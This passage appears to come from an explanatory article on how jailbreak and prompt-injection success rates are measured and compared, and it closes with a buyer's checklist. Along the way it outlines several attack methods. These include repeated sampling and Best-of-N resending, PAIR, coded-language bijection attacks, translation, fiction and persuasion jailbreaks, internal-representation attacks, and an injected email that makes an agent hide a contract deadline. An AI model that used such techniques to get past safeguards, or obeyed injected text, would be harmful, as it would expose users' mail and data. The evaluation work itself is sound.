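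Evaluators cannot observe the estimand directly, so they use a finite list of requests in place of D and a judge J in place of the success criterion. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence requires that the estimands are worth comparing, unlike a two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate. Measurement validity requires that each measured rate accurately reflects its estimand. Running more tests reduces random error but does not ensure that either condition is met.

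The list of requests can violate both conditions. A model may comply with 40% of the requests about adult content and 10% of those about crime only because the second list is harder. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate test in another. If both lists were samples of what real users ask, the two rates would at least measure how often the model complies in practice.

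Some lists also contain requests that aren't harmful. One benchmark of 160 "harmful" requests includes a question about using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the benchmark's ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The benchmark's creators had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

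### One attempt or several hundred

Comparisons of success rates most clearly lack conceptual coherence when the attacks get different numbers of attempts. A jailbreak called Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and changes the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token. Its inventors reported that it succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for GCG. For each request, they tried 49 settings, sampled eight responses with each, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. They sampled only one response per request for GCG.

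A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. The two percentages therefore estimate different quantities, the probability that a single response succeeds and, roughly, the probability that at least one of 392 does.

Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses per request with each setting to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the single-response success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, which give unlikely tokens a better chance of being sampled. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature.

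This happened because higher temperatures changed which requests could succeed. Many requests became less likely to succeed, but fewer had almost no chance, and even a small chance adds up over 49 attempts. The single-response rate rose more clearly for the smaller 7-billion-parameter model, so the settings do seem to matter somewhat on their own.

Repeating a request without a jailbreak can be surprisingly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 requests from the benchmark above to the smaller model unchanged 50 times, at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate.

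To calculate an attacker's advantage, we need a baseline with the same number of attempts as the attack. The original study's baseline for this model was 31%, from one response per request. Subtracting that from the attack's 88% gives an advantage of 0.57, but subtracting a baseline with as many attempts as the attack gives only 0.05, so most of the apparent advantage may have come from repeating the requests.

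### Why an average success rate isn't enough

Two attacks with the same single-attempt success rate can have different success rates over repeated attempts. Suppose each attack succeeds on 2% of attempts on average, and attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | Average | After 50 attempts | After unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% | 100% |
| 4% for half the requests, none for the rest | 2% | 44% | 50% |

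In the first row, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. In the second, it is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, but only for half the requests, which gives about 44% overall. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a tester reports only the 2% average.

The number of attempts allowed per request can reverse a ranking of attacks by success rate. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two jailbreaks of GPT-4.1-mini. One makes random changes to the letters in a request, and the other adds text written by a model trained for the purpose. The random changes had a lower success rate with one attempt per request but a higher one with 15.

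Feng and colleagues also predict the success rate for many attempts from a test with few. They assume that the chances of success for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. If R(n) is the share of requests with at least one success in n attempts, then for large n and N, approximately

R(N) = 1 − (1 − R(n)) × (n/N)^b

where b depends on how the chances are spread and is estimated from the test. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and b is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 84%.

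They tested this on 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. With 100 attempts per request, their predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which treats any request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible, was off by 12.04 points.

The beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as attempts increase. That would be wrong for the second row of the table, where half the requests can never succeed. The formula is also a power law, but the experiments in *Escaping Alignment* didn't follow a fixed one. It seems safer to use the formula for modest extrapolations than to predict the success rate after a million attempts.

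### Which version of the attack

Most attacks have adjustable settings, and researchers often report only the best result. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine versions of PAIR, a jailbreak in which a second language model repeatedly revises the request. The versions combined three instruction templates with one to three rounds of revision. They also tested 36 versions of bijection learning, which teaches the target model an invented code and then sends the request in it. The table shows the results for 100 harmful requests to the open model Mistral-7B.

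| Attack | Best version | Average version | Requests that at least one version jailbroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

Maple and colleagues recommend reporting all three numbers. The success rate of the best version shows what an attacker who knows the model well might achieve. Comparing it with the average shows how much success depends on finding that version. The last column matters to a defender who wants to know which requests are at risk.

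An attacker who tries 36 versions gets at least 36 attempts, so the 100% success rate should be compared with the rate from sending the plain request 36 times. The average depends on which versions the researchers included. Without the fifteen bijection versions that never succeeded, it would be 27.3%. The best version's score may be too high, because Maple and colleagues chose that version using the same 100 requests on which they report its score.

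### When the judge makes mistakes

Two tests can use the same requests and the same number of attempts and still give misleading results if the judge makes mistakes. With one response per request, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of successes detected × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two attacks each truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of those successes for each attack. The attacks differ only in how often the judge labels their failures as successes.

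| | True success | Successes detected | False-positive rate | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 10% | 90% | 5% | 13.5% |
| Attack B | 10% | 90% | 20% | 27% |

Attack B appears twice as effective as attack A. Most attempts fail, so even a modest false-positive rate produces many false successes.

A judge's false-positive rate can differ in practice because attacks and models produce different kinds of text. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of responding for a harmful answer, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still distort the comparison. In one of their examples, attacks succeed half the time on each system and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge misses more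 successes on the first system and raises more false alarms on the second.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* addresses this with a correction, published in 2025, that rearranges the formula above:

true rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) / (share of successes detected − false-positive rate)

For attack B, this gives (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is the correct rate. The two error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from both this sample and the main test.

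Using one calibration set for both attacks can save money, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows why this is risky. Suppose attack A's true rate is 15%, so its measured rate is 17.75%. If the tester applies A's error rates to both attacks, the corrected rates are 15% for A and about 26% for B. B still appears more effective than A, although it is less effective, and the correction has widened the gap from about 9 percentage points to 11.

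Fiedler found a similar reversal in real data on exam answers rather than attacks. On biology questions, using the same correction for two models gave a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one. One of the judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for the more accurate model but did considerably better for the other.

The denominator in the correction measures how well the judge distinguishes success from failure. If it is close to zero, a small error in either rate causes a large change in the result. This matters in practice for jailbreaks, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found judges performing close to chance. One of its comparisons included Best-of-N, an attack that resends slightly altered requests up to 10,000 times. Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. Combining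 several judges didn't reliably help, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

However, people labelled only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This sample contains many of the hard cases, so the judges may do better on ordinary responses. The correction also can't account for successes that the judge missed.

### A benchmark study from October 2026

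*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examined several of these problems by testing eight jailbreaks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, with the same 50 harmful requests. Three judges assessed the responses. The first, a keyword judge, counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third, the language model Qwen3-30B, scored how specific and convincing each answer was.

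The table gives average success rates over the three models for three of the attacks and for plain requests.

| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction stories | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Plain request, one response | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

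Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the three judges and last under the other. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final responses from Vicuna and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal but didn't help the attacker. The classifier recorded no successes for the science-fiction stories, so it isn't simply more lenient than the Qwen3 judge.

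A second experiment changed the number of attempts and kept the Qwen3 judge. On Vicuna, the science-fiction attack originally got one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while an attack that rewrites the request got five separate searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the science-fiction attack got five responses and the rewriting attack got one search of up to five rounds, their success rates were 66% and 16%. The second experiment still didn't equalize total computation, and it changed both the number of responses and the number of searches, so it can't show which change mattered more.

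The third experiment used no jailbreak. Llama 2 had refused all 50 plain requests in the main test, according to every judge. Nguyen and colleagues then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% for the keyword judge, 80% for the classifier and 50% for the Qwen3 judge. One of the researchers checked informally and put the share at about 42%.

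The check matters because false positives accumulate over attempts as well. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.7% of failed responses, independently each time, it would report success on about half the requests after 100 attempts even if no response had succeeded. The informal check suggests that most of the successes here were real, but it relied on one person's subjective criteria. If it is roughly right, a single refusal from this model is weak evidence of what a user could get from it by trying repeatedly.

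The study is small, and its models are much weaker than current ones. Qwen3-30B helped construct some of the attacks it later judged, and nobody repeated the full experiment to see how much the results vary. The study is strong evidence that a ranking can depend on the test, but only weak evidence about which of the eight attacks is best.

### Comparing different kinds of model

A classifier's error rate and an assistant's injection rate are both the share of cases in which φ returns 0, so they can seem directly comparable.

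The leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 26.29% of images under attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are no longer the newest, but the competition is a good example of what goes into an injection rate.

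The classifier's rate is the share of pictures for which a thorough search found a damaging change, while the competition's rate is the share of individual attempts that worked, including people's early drafts. We therefore can't conclude from these rates that agents are safer than image classifiers. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts would succeed 92% of the time.

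The attackers also had unusual advantages. They could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. But in most scenarios they had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, rather than an estimate of how often attacks happen. Calling a rate per attempt an upper bound seems too strong, since a more skilled group of attackers could succeed more often. A few skilled participants had a large influence on the results.

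Testers could make the attempts and the attackers more alike, but successful attacks would still differ in how much harm they do. A wrong label on a small picture of a frog harms nobody, and a spam message that reaches the inbox wastes a few seconds of its reader's time. In one competition scenario, the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary, so the user may miss the deadline.

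The overall damage from an attack is its success rate multiplied by the number of attempts and the harm per success. If 20% of 10,000 spam messages get past the filter and each wastes five seconds, the total loss is just under three hours. If 0.5% of 1,000 injected emails succeed, attackers get five users' private mail. Deciding which is worse requires putting a value on private mail, which can't be derived from the success rates.

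Comparing percentage improvements has the same problem, because halving the success rate per attempt can be useful or nearly useless depending on the number of attempts. A defence that reduces the chance of success per attempt from 2% to 1% reduces the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts from 64% to 39%. Over 500 attempts, it only reduces that chance from nearly 100% to 99%.

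### Whether an attack works on another model

Researchers can compare different kinds of model by testing whether an attack made for one model also works on another of the same kind. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers, language models and vision-language models. It compares an attack's success on the original model with its success on a new one, so it doesn't need to compare a wrong label with a harmful answer.

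They hypothesize that attacks on a model's input can transfer, while attacks on its internal representation usually can't. The representation is the list of numbers a model computes from its input before producing an output. Two models may learn nearly the same task but arrange these numbers differently.

Suppose two spam filters give every message the same score. Filter A stores the amount of sales talk in its first internal number and the familiarity of the wording in its second, and filter B stores them the other way round. A respelled message that gets past A also gets past B, because their scores always match. But if a spammer could lower the first number directly, the message would be more likely to get past A, because the recorded amount of sales talk would fall, and less likely to get past B, because the recorded familiarity of the wording would fall instead.

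Gupta and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the second model's representation is a random rotation of the first's, the best internal attack on the first has no effect on the second on average. Regardless of direction, the typical size of its effect on the second is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first, where H is the number of internal values. With 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the proof illustrates the idea but does not establish it for them.

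The experiments mostly fit the hypothesis:

| Kind of model | Attack on the input | Attack on the representation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | Transferred with similar or slightly lower success | Much less successful on other classifiers |
| Language models | Text attacks had transferred in earlier work | Mostly failed on independently developed models |
| Vision-language models | Text attacks transferred, with success from 0% to 100% | Image attacks had failed to transfer in earlier work |

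Internal attacks did transfer between versions of one language model that had been fine-tuned differently. The representations of these versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. For independently developed models, the average was below 0.05.

The last cell of the table needs explaining because a picture is also an input. Gupta and colleagues argue that in many vision-language models, an adapter converts the picture into internal values for the language model, so changing the picture is more like changing the representation. This is plausible, and attacks on the values after the adapter did transfer. But Qi and colleagues found that some of their altered pictures worked to some extent on other models, so the rule can't be absolute.

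The percentages for different kinds of model still can't be compared directly. For the classifiers, success meant a particular wrong label, while for the language models a judge scored how helpful and harmful the response was. The pattern does carry over, and it could help a mail service decide what to test. If the service's assistant is a fine-tuned version of a public model, an attacker may learn more by practising on that public model than on an unrelated one.

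### A checklist for published comparisons

Suppose a vendor advertises that strangers' emails hijack its assistant 1% of the time and a rival's assistant 4% of the time. A buyer could ask:

1. **What counted as a success?** Forwarding private mail, drafting a reply and merely mentioning the attacker's instruction are different failures.
2. **What is the percentage a share of?** It could be a share of attempts, of emails, or of goals that succeeded at least once.
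3. **How many attempts did each attacker get?** The limit on attempts, the stopping rule and any work on other models should be the same for both assistants, or the report should give results for several budgets.
4. **Did the attackers have the same access and skill?** Emails tuned against the rival's assistant will probably make the vendor's look better.
5. **Where did the tasks and attacks come from?** Both assistants should face the same ones, and these should resemble the mail that users receive.
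6. **Which versions of each attack did the testers try?** A report of only the best version should say how many others there were and whether the testers chose it on the same tasks.
7. **What happened without the attack?** The baseline needs the same settings and the same number of attempts.
8. **How often was the judge wrong for each assistant?** People should have checked a sample of both assistants' responses, including some that the judge counted as failed attacks. If the testers picked the best of many responses, they should have checked the judge on that whole procedure.
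9. **How uncertain are the numbers?** With 50 independent tasks, a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Repeating the whole test shows how much the result depends on chance.
10. **Does the conclusion match the test?** A lower injection rate is evidence about injections under the tested conditions, and the assistant with the lower rate may still be easier to jailbreak or cause more damage when an attack succeeds.
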